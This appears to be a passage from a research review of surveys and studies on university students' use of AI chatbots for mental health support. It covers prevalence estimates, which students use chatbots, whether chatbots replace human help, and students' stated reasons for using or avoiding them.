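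In early 2024, the reported share of students using AI for mental health support depended heavily on whether researchers calculated it among all students or only among those who used AI. In a survey of 428 students by Rackoff and colleagues, 211 had ever used a chatbot for any purpose. The 20 who had used one for mental health support were 5% of all respondents but 9.5% of chatbot users.

That difference has almost disappeared. In HEPI's December 2025 survey, 95% of students used AI in at least one way. At that rate, if 25% of all students used AI for mental health support, they would make up just over 26% of AI users. Bodner and colleagues' figure for AI users can therefore be compared more safely with figures for all students from 2026 than with those from 2024, though its other problems remain.

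Among students with probable depression or generalised anxiety disorder in the survey by Rackoff and colleagues, 8% had sought support from a chatbot. In a survey of 499 American adults with mental health conditions, included by Bodner and colleagues, 49% of those who used language models used them for mental health support. That figure is no guide to students in general, most of whom do not have such a condition.

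### Age and recruitment

Use rises with age. In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 10% of respondents aged 12 to 14 (23 of 229) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with about 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 24.1% of those aged 18 to 21. A figure for "young people" that includes many 13-year-olds will therefore usually be too low for university students.

Use may keep rising with age after the usual student years. In a poll of British adults, it peaked at 64% among 25- to 34-year-olds and fell to 15% among people aged 55 and over, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. The 64% is so far above the figures from student surveys that it probably reflects the poll's wording or sample as well as age. Still, if people in their late twenties do use AI this way more than undergraduates do, the many over-25s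 in Cibyl's sample would have raised its overall figure of 33%.

How students are recruited can matter as much as their age. The Belgian students received course credit, had chosen to study psychology, and knew the survey's topic before they began. The students surveyed by Rackoff and colleagues also received course credit, but their figure was only 5%, so credit alone does not produce a high figure.

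Online panels may also include fake respondents. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that bots may produce 30% to 50% of responses to some online surveys. In their review, average reported use was 19% across five surveys that verified respondents' identities and 35.8% across 14 that did not verify them or did not say whether they had. The two sets differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that fake respondents cause the gap, but it is still a reason to give the surveys by McBain and colleagues more weight than a quick web poll.

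Two polls in the review show how little can be concluded from a single figure. On 5–8 December 2025, a George Mason University survey of 507 adults found that 53.6% used AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. On 10–15 December, a survey of 1,000 adults for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that 15% used it for help with mental health or wellbeing. Bodner and colleagues list both samples as nationally representative. Behaviour cannot have changed that much in a week, so the difference must come from the questions, the samples or how the researchers calculated the percentages.

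### Whether use is growing

The two surveys by McBain and colleagues are the best evidence of growth because they used nearly the same question in the same country. The share of respondents who used AI for mental health support rose by almost half, from 13.1% to 19.2%. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, puts the increase at 60%. Comparing the rounded figures, "one in eight" and "one in five", gives this result. The later paper also dates the first survey to 2024, but the original paper gives February and March 2025, so the two surveys were about nine months apart.

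The comparison is good but imperfect. The November question added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and stress is common among people who would not call themselves sad, angry or nervous. The November survey also used one panel instead of two, and its sample was older, with 12- to 14-year-olds making up 20% of it after weighting, down from 30%. Applying the November rates to the earlier mix of ages gives about 18%, so the change in age explains roughly one of the six percentage points.

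The surveys provide much weaker evidence of growth among people of university age, whose share rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%. With 147 respondents in the first survey and 322 in the second, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about ten, and the weighting adds somewhat more uncertainty. Most of the overall increase came from under-18s, whose share rose from about 8% to about 16% (calculated from the published percentages).

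Regular use did not clearly grow. The share of all respondents who sought advice at least monthly was 8.6% in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. These respondents made up 65.5% of users in the first survey and 42.8% of a larger group of users in the second. The increase was therefore among people who used AI for this purpose less than once a month. Some may have been new users trying it out, and some may have answered yes only because the question now mentioned stress.

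The difference between the 5% found by Rackoff and colleagues in 2024 and Bath's 25.1% in 2026 is not a reliable measure of growth, because the surveys covered different countries, asked different questions and recruited students differently. Use of AI for mental health support very likely did grow between early 2024 and 2026, because many more students now use chatbots. In HEPI's surveys of UK undergraduates, the share using AI for any purpose rose from 66% in the 2024 survey to 92% in 2025 and 95% in 2026.

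That spread would not be enough to explain 25%. If 9.5% of chatbot users sought mental health support, as in the 2024 American survey, and 95% of students used chatbots, the share of all students would be 9%. The rest of the difference would have to come from users becoming more willing to seek support from chatbots, or from differences between the surveys. Nearly every student now uses AI, so further growth in mental health use must come mainly from students who already use it for something else.

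The other British figures cannot show whether use has changed over time. HEPI first included wellbeing options in its 2026 survey, so there are no earlier results to compare. Cibyl's sample changed so much in a year that even an identical question would have reached a different population.

### A credible range for late 2026

Probably about 15% to 30% of university students in the UK and US have used AI for mental health support at least once in the previous six months to a year, counting advice about stress or low mood as well as anything resembling therapy. The middle of the range is more likely than either end. HEPI's three options imply between 15% and 27% within a single term, and the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues found that 24.1% of people aged 18 to 21 had ever used AI this way. Bath's 25.1% would fall to about 18% if users were one and a half times as likely as non-users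 to answer the survey.

Cibyl's 33% is just above the range, but it comes from an older sample and a broad question, and 18% of the same respondents named AI when asked where they turned for help. The 40% in Belgium comes from one small group of psychology students. The 66% that Daswani and colleagues found in British Columbia comes from a survey whose introduction probably attracted AI users. Both of these figures could be accurate for the students who answered but far too high for students in general. The 5% from early 2024 is now too old to set the lower end of the range.

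Narrower kinds of use are less common. Based on HEPI and Bath, about 8% or 9% of students appear to use AI as something like a counsellor, therapist or coach. Around one student in ten probably uses AI for mental health support monthly, though that estimate relies on Americans aged 12 to 21 and the small Belgian group. Elsewhere, the surveys are too few and their questions too different to give even a rough range.

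## Which students use it and whether it replaces other help

Survey results are much more consistent on which students use AI for mental health support than on how many do. Distressed students use it more than others. Among Bath's respondents, for example, those with very low wellbeing used it more. The surveys provide much less evidence on why distressed students use it more, or on whether chatbots replace other help.

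### The OxWell survey of English pupils

The largest source is the OxWell Student Survey, which University of Oxford researchers run in English secondary schools and further education colleges. Okechukwu and colleagues analysed answers from 24,132 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18, who took part between February and May 2025. Of these, 662 (2.7%) had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The researchers tested ten characteristics together, so each odds ratio below is adjusted for the others.

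| Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio for using AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 3.27 | 2.64–4.04 |
| "Other" ethnic group | 3.27 | 2.44–4.33 |
| Trans or gender diverse | 2.24 | 1.61–3.09 |
| Often short of food | 1.87 | 1.18–2.85 |
| Often lonely | 1.58 | 1.20–2.10 |
| Bullied two or three times a month | 1.57 | 1.05–2.28 |
| More depression and anxiety symptoms (per standard deviation) | 1.46 | 1.32–1.62 |
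| Bullied once, twice or a few times in recent months | 1.42 | 1.14–1.76 |
| Ever self-harmed | 1.39 | 1.09–1.78 |

Because so few pupils used AI this way, these odds ratios are close to ratios of percentages. If 2% of one group used it, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 6% of the other group did.

The figure for depression and anxiety looks small because it is given per standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. A pupil one standard deviation above the average has 1.46 times the odds of an average pupil, and a pupil two above has about 2.1 times the odds (1.46 × 1.46). This is in addition to any difference due to loneliness or self-harm, which often accompany depression.

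Ethnicity had the largest odds ratios, and pupils from every minority ethnic background were more likely than White pupils to use AI for support. The survey doesn't show why. Stigma, a shortage of suitable services, or greater use of chatbots in general among some groups could all contribute. The analysis did not account for general AI use, which was not among the ten characteristics.

OxWell was not a random sample. The researchers recruited schools mainly through local authorities, and most were in Oxfordshire or Liverpool. Of the 32,102 pupils who agreed to take part, a quarter stopped before they reached the question on AI. Pupils answered during the school day, so the survey also missed anyone too unwell to attend. These gaps could change the 2.7% figure considerably but, as with non-response at Bath, they matter less for comparisons between groups.

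### American students and young adults

The 18% figure from Mass General Brigham came from 675 American college students at an art and design school and a large public university, according to Fordham University. The paper, "Clinical and sociodemographic predictors of AI use for mental health among college students", by Liu and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Affective Disorders*. Students with severe anxiety, suicidality or at least moderate depression were about twice as likely as others to have used AI this way. Use was also higher among Asian students, as in England. Using AI for other things, such as schoolwork or planning a trip, was one of the strongest predictors, which makes it more plausible that the ethnic differences in England reflect differences in general AI use.

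Use also varies by sex and age, at least in the US. In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, the adjusted odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were 2.10 times as high for females as for males, and 3.65 times as high for those aged 18 to 21 as for those aged 12 to 14. Okechukwu and colleagues do not list girls among the groups more likely to use AI, but they adjusted for symptoms of depression and anxiety, which girls tend to report more often, and this may have removed a difference between the sexes.

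A team led by John-Patrick Allem at Rutgers University surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, not all of them students. The paper, by Russell and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in late 2026, according to Хусаинов's *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой* (2026). The survey found that 34.1% had used a generative AI chatbot for help with mental health problems and 27% had done so in the past month. Recent users had 2.29 times the adjusted odds of clinically significant depression symptoms and 1.88 times the odds of anxiety symptoms, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026).

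These figures also compare odds, which exaggerate differences in likelihood when, as here, the behaviour and the symptoms are both common. If 30% of the other young adults had such depression symptoms, an odds ratio of 2.29 would mean that about 50% of recent users had them, roughly 1.7 times the percentage among the others.

24 Канал presents the 34.1% as a rise from 22.2% and 24.1%, which match the figures for 18- to 21-year-olds from McBain and colleagues. The newer survey covered an older group and asked a different question, so the comparison is weak evidence of growth. The newer survey also found that 27% had used AI for support in the past month, while McBain and colleagues found that 8.2% of people aged 12 to 21 sought such advice at least monthly. Age explains some of the gap, as does the fact that past-month users include people who had just tried a chatbot for the first time. But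 about four in five of the young adults who had ever used AI for support had done so within the past month, so the estimate that about one student in ten does so monthly may be too low.

Yusen Zhai and colleagues studied a broader behaviour, asking AI health questions of any kind, including physical health, in a sample of nearly 100,000 young adults. The data are from 2023–24, when far fewer people used chatbots. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports that about 52% of those who asked AI about health screened positive for anxiety, compared with about 43% of the others. For depression, the figures were about 47% and 38%. The release gives these differences as 52% greater odds for anxiety and 46% for depression. In terms of probability, people who asked AI about health were about 21% more likely to screen positive for anxiety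 and 24% more likely to screen positive for depression.

The same pattern appears outside the student population. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey of Israeli adults who already used generative AI, published by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. Of the 584 respondents, 29.3% had used it at least once for emotional support or help with coping. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47%, according to the Israeli science site article *בסקר ישראלי, 47% ממשתמשי הבינה המלאכותית שדיווחו על מצוקה קשה פנו אליה* (בליזובסקי, 2026). If a fifth of the sample was in severe distress, the share among everyone else would be about 25%. The summary of NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026) says that one in three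 of "almost 600 Israelis" had turned to AI, but omits that all of them were already AI users. The share among Israeli adults in general would be lower.

*New Horizons in Higher Education* covers 298 health sciences undergraduates at a private university in the United Arab Emirates, 206 of whom had ever used an AI chatbot, mostly Snapchat's. Users had more depression and anxiety, but the survey deserves less weight because it counted chatbot use for any purpose and its adjusted results look wrong. An odds ratio normally falls near the middle of its confidence interval on a multiplicative scale. The published odds ratio for anxiety is 1.05, but the middle of its interval, 1.01 to 1.21, is about 1.11.

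### Why distressed students use AI more

Distress could lead students to use AI, using AI could make distress worse, or something else, such as loneliness, could cause both. An odds ratio cannot distinguish between these, because it is the same whether AI use is predicted from distress or distress from AI use. In the earlier example of 200 students, the odds of using AI were 2.15 times as high in the low-wellbeing group. Of the 55 AI users, 35 had low wellbeing and 20 did not (odds of 1.75). Of the 145 non-users, 65 had low wellbeing and 80 did not (odds of 0.81). The odds of low wellbeing were therefore also 2.15 times as high among AI users. OxWell predicts AI use from symptoms and Zhai's study predicts symptoms from AI use, but the researchers' choice of which to predict is not evidence of cause.

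If distress leads students to use chatbots, low mood should come before use. Use should rise in the weeks after a break-up or a failed exam and fall when students recover. Giving a chatbot to randomly chosen students should not make them unhappier. Some link of this kind is almost inevitable, since untroubled students have little reason to ask for support. The paper on the Emirates survey also gives help-seeking as the likely explanation.

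If use worsens distress, students who start using a chatbot should get worse compared with equally distressed students who don't, and those who stop should improve. Zhai describes one way this could happen. A person worried about a symptom asks for reassurance, gets an answer, thinks of a new doubt and asks again, which keeps the worry going. A search engine can encourage the same habit, but a chatbot answers every follow-up directly, usually in a confident tone. The effect of use on distress and the effect of distress on use could both occur and strengthen each other.

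In a survey of US adults reported by HMP Global Learning Network, people who used AI daily scored 1.08 points higher on depressive symptoms than non-users, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. These estimates are too uncertain to rank, but they show no sign that symptoms rise steadily with heavier use. The survey measured AI use in general, not just for mental health support, and even a steady rise could have occurred because more distressed people use AI more.

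If loneliness leads to both the symptoms and the AI use, the link between them should shrink or disappear among people who are equally lonely. In OxWell, depression and anxiety symptoms still predicted AI use after the researchers adjusted for loneliness, bullying, food insecurity, and parents' mental health and substance use. Loneliness therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole link, but questionnaires measure it imperfectly, and the researchers couldn't adjust for causes they didn't measure.

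Even if the link did shrink, that would not prove a common cause. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,379 Chinese students in which loneliness statistically connected depression with using AI for company. The researchers interpreted this as a chain in which depression makes students lonely and loneliness leads them to use a chatbot. But if loneliness caused both depression and chatbot use, accounting for it would shrink the link between them in the same way. Because the survey measured everything at one time, both explanations fit the data equally well.

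### Studies that follow the same people over time

Researchers who question the same people at least twice can check which change comes first. The usual method is a cross-lagged model, which in its simplest form is a pair of equations:

later distress = *a* × earlier distress + *b* × earlier AI use

later AI use = *c* × earlier AI use + *d* × earlier distress

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how much people stay the same. If distress leads to use, *d* should be above zero, and if use worsens distress, *b* should be above zero. A lasting common cause can still make the results misleading. For example, if long-standing loneliness drives both distress and use, each questionnaire gives a rough reading of that loneliness. Two rough readings predict later distress better than one, so *b* can be above zero even if chatbots have no effect.

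In China's Henan Province, 刘 and colleagues followed 221 students at one university for six months. Students who were more anxious at the start later had stronger motives to use AI for escape and social contact, and those who were more depressed had stronger motives to use it for escape. Motives for using AI did not predict later mental health. This pattern is consistent with distress leading to use, but a sample of 221 can reliably detect only standardised effects of about 0.19 or larger (where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so the study would probably have missed a small harmful effect. It also measured students' motives for using AI rather than how much they used it.

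In a larger Chinese study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) matched the answers of 1,200 students across three surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after accounting for their earlier loneliness. But feeling supported by AI at the first or second survey also predicted more anxiety about social situations at the next one, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The apparent benefit for loneliness appeared among students who began with strong support from family and friends but was not significant among those who began with little, so AI support may have done least for the students who most lacked human support.

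Hu rightly does not treat these as causal effects. The study measured how supported students felt, not how often they used a chatbot or how much time they spent with other people. Students joined in whole classes, but the data don't include which class each student was in. Because classmates tend to resemble each other, the results are less certain than the published significance tests suggest.

Studies of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character, cover longer periods but look at use that is less like ordinary student use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for such characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. People who stayed more engaged had lower wellbeing, and this was mostly associated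 with spending less time with others in person.

The effects were small. Participants whose chatbot use at follow-up was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation less of that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a fall in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations. It is also unclear which change came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured all three at follow-up. Chatbots may have drawn people away from their friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have talked to chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the follow-up, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

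*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to compare users of Replika, a companion app, with similar people over time. It found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the Replika users' posts. Aalto University's article on the study, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, calls it one of the first causal studies of its kind at scale. Whether it shows causation depends on whether the comparison accounted for why people began using Replika. If someone installs it the week after a divorce, for example, their posts may well turn darker whatever the app does. Posts are also only an indirect sign of how their writers feel.

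Following people over time without a comparison group provides even weaker evidence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes this point about an experiment in which ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely but also socialised less. The experiment had no group that didn't use the chatbot, so those changes could have been ordinary trends. Similar changes among students could easily be ordinary trends too, since many students arrive in September knowing nobody and have friends by December.

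Distress leading students to use chatbots is the best-supported explanation for most of the link between the two. It fits the Henan results and assumes only that people look for help when they feel bad. It is unclear whether chatbots also make some people worse, and the more worrying evidence comes from heavy use of companion chatbots. A better observational study would recruit students before term starts, ask them about their mood every week and, with consent, collect the dates of their chatbot conversations. That would show whether mood dropped before or after a burst of use, though only random assignment could rule out an unmeasured factor causing both.

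### Whether AI takes the place of other help

In OxWell, 610 of the 662 pupils who had used AI for support (92.1%) had also had some other mental health support that year. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that AI supplements other help rather than replacing it. The breakdown by the most formal help each pupil had is more mixed:

| Most formal help besides AI | Pupils | Share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
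| Health services or social care | 305 | 46% |
| School, community, friends or family | about 248 | 37% |
| Other online sources only | about 57 | 9% |
| None | 52 | 8% |

The two middle rows are calculated from the published percentages. For about 57 pupils, "other support" meant another online source, so the share with offline help was closer to 84%. The 52 pupils who had only AI are about two in every thousand surveyed. The researchers point out that schools and doctors can easily miss these pupils. There were too few for a regression analysis of their characteristics.

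The wording of the OxWell question may have raised the 92.1% figure. Pupils were asked where they had gone for support, and people tend not to mention casual chatbot use when answering that kind of question. If pupils with no other help were the most likely to leave it out, the survey missed a larger share of those who used only AI.

The 92.1% figure for AI users is less remarkable than it looks, because one would partly expect a high figure for the users of any source. In the 2023 wave of the survey, 27% of pupils had received mental health support in the past year, and more than half of those had combined several sources, according to *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026). Users of any single source will have other help even more often than that, because a pupil with several sources counts as a user of each. For example, if 45 pupils use one source and 55 use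 three, there are 210 uses in total, and 165 of them (79%) are by pupils with other help.

Students who use both AI and human support may still get less human support than they would have without a chatbot. Suppose 100 students would each have had ten conversations with friends during a bad term. With a chatbot available, each has five with friends and takes the other five problems to the chatbot. Conversations with friends have fallen by half, but all 100 students would truthfully report both kinds of support, so a question about whether they had any help in the past year cannot detect the drop.

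The fact that 52 pupils had only AI for support does not prove that it replaced other help. Without a chatbot, some might have talked to a parent or teacher, while others might have talked to nobody.

24 Канал reports that in the survey by Allem and colleagues, recent users were 50% more likely than others to seek support from friends and 63% more likely to seek it from family. These figures probably compare odds, like the study's other results. If 40% of non-users turned to friends, 50% greater odds would mean that 50% of users did. The results are less reassuring than they seem, because distressed people both talk to friends about their problems more and use AI more, which alone could produce the difference.

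AI users could be more likely than non-users to talk to friends about their problems even if chatbots replaced some of those conversations. Suppose 70% of distressed young adults and 30% of others talk to friends about their problems, and that half of AI users but only a fifth of non-users are distressed. If chatbots had no effect on who talks to friends, 50% of users and 38% of non-users would do so. If chatbots stopped a tenth of the users who would have talked to friends from doing so, the figure for users would drop to 45%, still above the figure for non-users. Adjusting for symptoms would help correct for this, as long as the measure of symptoms captured most of the distress.

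The same survey found no significant link between recent AI use and seeking professional help. 24 Канал also reports this result, but its headline translates as young people increasingly turning to AI "instead of psychologists", which the survey did not show. However, recent users had more symptoms, and people with more symptoms would normally see professionals more often. If the analysis did not adjust for symptoms, the lack of a difference could mean that some users were forgoing care they would otherwise have sought. Cost could also explain the lack of a difference, since 35.9% of those who used AI for support mentioned that it was cheaper than therapy, and people who cannot afford a therapist are not replacing one with a chatbot.

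Other American surveys do link AI use with professional help. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the adjusted odds of having asked a chatbot for advice. *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety*, an analysis of the 2023–24 Healthy Minds Study, found that more anxious students were more likely both to use AI for health and to see mental health professionals. Even among students who used AI for health, the more anxious ones saw professionals more. These results count against the idea that AI users are a separate group who avoid professionals, but they do not measure how many appointments the same students would have made without AI.

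Asking people directly gives some evidence of whether AI replaces other help. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that, among 511 US adults aged 18 to 49, 28.4% used counselling less, 57.3% used it the same amount and 14.3% used it more. These answers appear to concern counselling from a person. The evidence is rough because people cannot easily judge what they would have done without AI, and some may need less counselling because they have recovered.

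Trends in human help are no clearer. Cibyl found a fall in the share of students turning to friends and partners, which could mean chatbots are replacing them, but its sample also changed. A stronger test would give randomly chosen students access to a chatbot and count their conversations with friends and their counselling appointments over a term. Failing that, researchers could ask students whom they contacted first on their last bad evening, whether they contacted anyone else, and what they would have done if the chatbot had been unavailable.

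### Whether AI users wanted more help

Of the 580 OxWell pupils who rated the support they got from AI, 55.9% found it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. In American surveys, about nine in ten young users found such advice at least "somewhat" helpful. Part of that gap is probably because OxWell offered a neutral option, whereas a lukewarm pupil in an American survey might have settled on "somewhat helpful". Ratings differed little between groups, except that Asian pupils were more likely to find AI helpful (adjusted odds ratio 2.14).

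Among pupils who used AI, 63.2% had wanted more support of some kind during the year. The adjusted odds of wanting more support were about twice as high for those who had self-harmed (2.12) and for those who were often lonely (2.06). The odds were 3.25 times as high for pupils who were often short of food, but this estimate is very imprecise (interval 1.06 to 12.28).

Okechukwu and colleagues interpret the combination as a sign that AI only partly fills a gap in support. That may be right, but the question covered the whole year, so the answers don't show whether pupils wanted more support before or after they used AI. A pupil on a waiting list might have wanted more support in January, tried ChatGPT in March because of it, and still be waiting. Another might have tried ChatGPT first, found it useless and only then wanted a counsellor. To tell whether AI users are unusually short of help,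 we would also need to know what share of equally distressed pupils who had support from other sources, but had not used AI, wanted more.

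## What students say about using it

Students who use a chatbot for support mostly say they want an immediate reply and don't want to involve another person. Those who refuse to use one often say they would need another person. These reasons come mainly from interviews, written accounts and studies of attitudes.

### The four main studies

*Understanding University Students' Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps* (Groot, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews of about half an hour each with 21 students at the University of Bath. The researchers recruited in the psychology and computer science departments and excluded anyone who was in treatment for a mental health condition or who reached a cut-off score for depression or anxiety, so the interviews leave out the kind of student who used AI most in the later Bath survey. The interviews took place in April and May 2023, about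 six months after ChatGPT's release. Some students had never used such a tool and spoke hypothetically, and many did not separate AI from ordinary wellbeing apps.

*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts in April 2024 from 270 adults in 29 countries, including 119 students. Each participant described a specific time they had gone to ChatGPT for support, what they asked, how they felt and how effective they thought it was. The researchers recruited them by screening 4,387 members of a paid research site and excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice. That rule probably removed many people who had tried it and disliked it, so the fact that only one participant rated ChatGPT as not helpful at all is weak evidence that it helps.

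The survey of 392 University of British Columbia students by Daswani and colleagues also included only students who used AI at least monthly for some purpose, which helps explain why two-thirds had used ChatGPT for mental health. Students answered online, mostly by choosing from lists, and could enter a draw for a $25 gift card.

In *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, Chan and Tse (2026) studied 69 secondary pupils in Hong Kong aged 13 to 17. As part of an online course on AI, the pupils watched a video, tested a chatbot with emotional messages and wrote about whether they would open up to an AI therapist. Eighteen fully supported the idea, 28 opposed it, 16 would use one for minor matters, five were unsure and two did not say. About half the pupils (34) would therefore use an AI therapist for something. The instructions called for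 both advantages and concerns, and the course covered AI ethics, so a pupil who mentioned privacy may have been repeating a lesson rather than explaining their own choice.

Small interview studies are useful for identifying students' reasons, but they give only a rough idea of how common each reason is. If one student in ten held a particular view, 21 randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one of them about 89% of the time (1 − 0.9²¹). But if four of the 21 gave a particular reason, the share among all students could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 40%. Both calculations assume random selection, which none of these studies used. A study of regular users, for example, can miss the most common reason for giving up, however many people it includes.

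### Why students turn to a chatbot

Availability is the reason students choose most often. Of the 73 Belgian students surveyed by Bernaerts and colleagues, 63% used a chatbot because it was always there. One of the Hong Kong pupils liked getting quick reassurance "without needing to book an appointment". *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, describes a person who turned to AI between therapy sessions and when distressed at night. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, a clinician described students who had no trusted adult to turn to and for whom ChatGPT was "kind of the last resort".

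Yet availability does not seem to determine which students use AI. Park, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, asked 1,155 students at a university in the south-eastern US to rate both kinds of help on scales from 0 to 100. Once the analysis included their other beliefs, students who found AI more accessible were not reliably more likely to intend to use it for their mental health. Students were more likely to intend to use it if they thought it could offer emotional support, help with relationships and personal replies. Perhaps nearly everyone agrees that chatbots are easy to reach, so that belief does not predict who uses them. Availability may still explain why a student opens ChatGPT at two in the morning instead of waiting for a counsellor.

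Students mentioned cost less often. Only 19% of the Belgian students chose it as a reason, although 90% used free chatbots. In the American survey, believing that therapy was affordable was the strongest predictor of students' intention to see a therapist, but students who thought AI was affordable were, if anything, slightly less keen to use it. Price seems to put students off therapy more than it draws them to chatbots. Price may matter less where students can get free counselling on campus.

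Many students value not being judged. A Bath student whom Groot and colleagues call Hayley had held back when she started therapy because she wondered what the therapist would think of her. With an app, she said, "you can be as blunt and honest as you want". Nearly half of the Belgian students found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, a third chose anonymity as a reason, and a fifth had used one to discuss intimacy or sexuality.

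Students can still feel embarrassed about using software for support. Another Bath student worried that someone might see a mental health app on his phone and assume something was wrong with him. A ChatGPT icon wouldn't suggest this, since most students have the app for coursework. But some people judge themselves for using it. A 23-year-old woman told Luo and colleagues that she "felt like a loser" for choosing to talk to AI.

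Students also use AI to avoid burdening others, since even a friend who would never judge them can get tired or worried. One woman in the same study felt guilty about how much she had talked about her breakup and didn't want to bother her friends any more. A 22-year-old used ChatGPT when she felt depressed or suicidal and could not tell anyone without worrying them. Not telling anyone is also dangerous in her case, because a worried friend might come round or call for help. Students can also worry about burdening professionals, and a Bath interviewee liked not "wasting a GP's time". At British Columbia, 102 of the 392 students (26%) said they had never spoken to anyone such as a friend or relative about their mental health.

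*The role of AI in mental health*, by Khuld and Galib Ahmed, gives the clearest example of chatbots helping people find words. It analysed 150 public posts and discussions from Reddit, Facebook groups and a mental health forum. Some posters wrote out their thoughts at length, read the chatbot's more orderly reply, and used it to describe their situation more clearly in the next message. The posters were not specifically students, and people who post about AI support may have unusually strong feelings about it.

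A student can then take those words to someone else. About 40% of students in one survey used AI to practise skills such as having a hard conversation, according to Harvard's graduate school of arts and sciences. Some of the Hong Kong pupils thought a chatbot could help a person "build up the courage to talk to someone". These students might get more support from other people as a result, though students who use a chatbot to avoid burdening their friends might get less.

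### An episode from first message to outcome

The main steps of the following episode come from people's accounts and from the most common answers in the Belgian survey, but no single participant described all of it.

A student has broken up with her partner and feels that her friends have heard enough about it. She opens the free version of ChatGPT on her phone. She already uses it for other things, so asking about the breakup does not feel like deciding to seek help. She types a long, muddled message asking how to feel better and whether she is overreacting. Several participants in the study by Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT some form of that second question.

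The reply arrives within seconds. It offers sympathy, explains that her feelings are common after a breakup, and lists things to try. The list could apply to anybody, so she explains more clearly what specifically is bothering her, and the second reply suits her better. She stops after about ten minutes. Among the Belgian students, 81% said their conversations usually lasted 15 minutes or less.

Many of the participants felt calmer after using AI. The later effects varied much more. One 25-year-old man followed ChatGPT's advice and said his marks improved greatly. Others came away lonelier or annoyed because the sympathy seemed fake. One Reddit user felt better for a while, but the uncertainty that had prompted the conversation remained. These are people's own accounts, often from memory.

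Students probably won't mention these conversations to a professional. Of the 42 Belgian students who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about using AI, although half of the 42 had finished therapy, possibly before they first tried a chatbot. Students may also go weeks without using AI again. A Bath interviewee expected to stop once she felt more stable, "until I need it next time".

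### Why others refuse

Many students who don't use a chatbot for support see no need for one, rather than having rejected the idea. Most of the Bath interviewees said they felt well and didn't need it. If they wanted to lift their mood, they would rather go for a run, play squash or see friends. The objections that non-users list may therefore not explain why they stayed away. A student who sincerely dislikes the privacy risks may have stayed away simply because nothing was wrong.

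Some who tried a chatbot found the replies shallow or generic. One of the Hong Kong pupils told ChatGPT about being heartbroken and got cheerful advice whatever they wrote. A 22-year-old woman in the study by Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play a therapist, but found its answers "really general and obvious". Others resented being sent elsewhere. "Not helpful at all, only told me to visit a doctor," wrote a 24-year-old man. The researchers think such replies often came from safety measures, which users took for coldness, so a reply that disappoints the user can still be the right one.

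The accounts of cold replies date from early 2024, and newer chatbots are more fluent. Another complaint is that chatbots agree too readily. In *AI and the mental health crisis* (Dellplain, 2025), Rishika Daswani, who led the British Columbia survey, said that ChatGPT could be "a bit of an echo chamber" and that its flattery might have raised students' ratings of it. Among the American students, doubts about reliability were the strongest deterrent. Students whose doubts were one standard deviation above average scored about five points lower on the 100-point scale of intention to use AI, with other beliefs held equal.

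Some students also object to the lack of human care, which better replies would not necessarily fix. Bath students said that a doctor can notice a facial expression and that "sometimes you just sort of need a person". Hong Kong pupils said that a therapist has a life of their own and may have been through something similar. In *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth*, students valued chatbots for practical advice but wanted real compassion when they were under great stress. Groot and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less heard when they knew that a reply came from AI, even though the AI had recognised their emotions more accurately than the human writers. However, several of Luo and colleagues' participants felt cared for even though they knew nobody was there.

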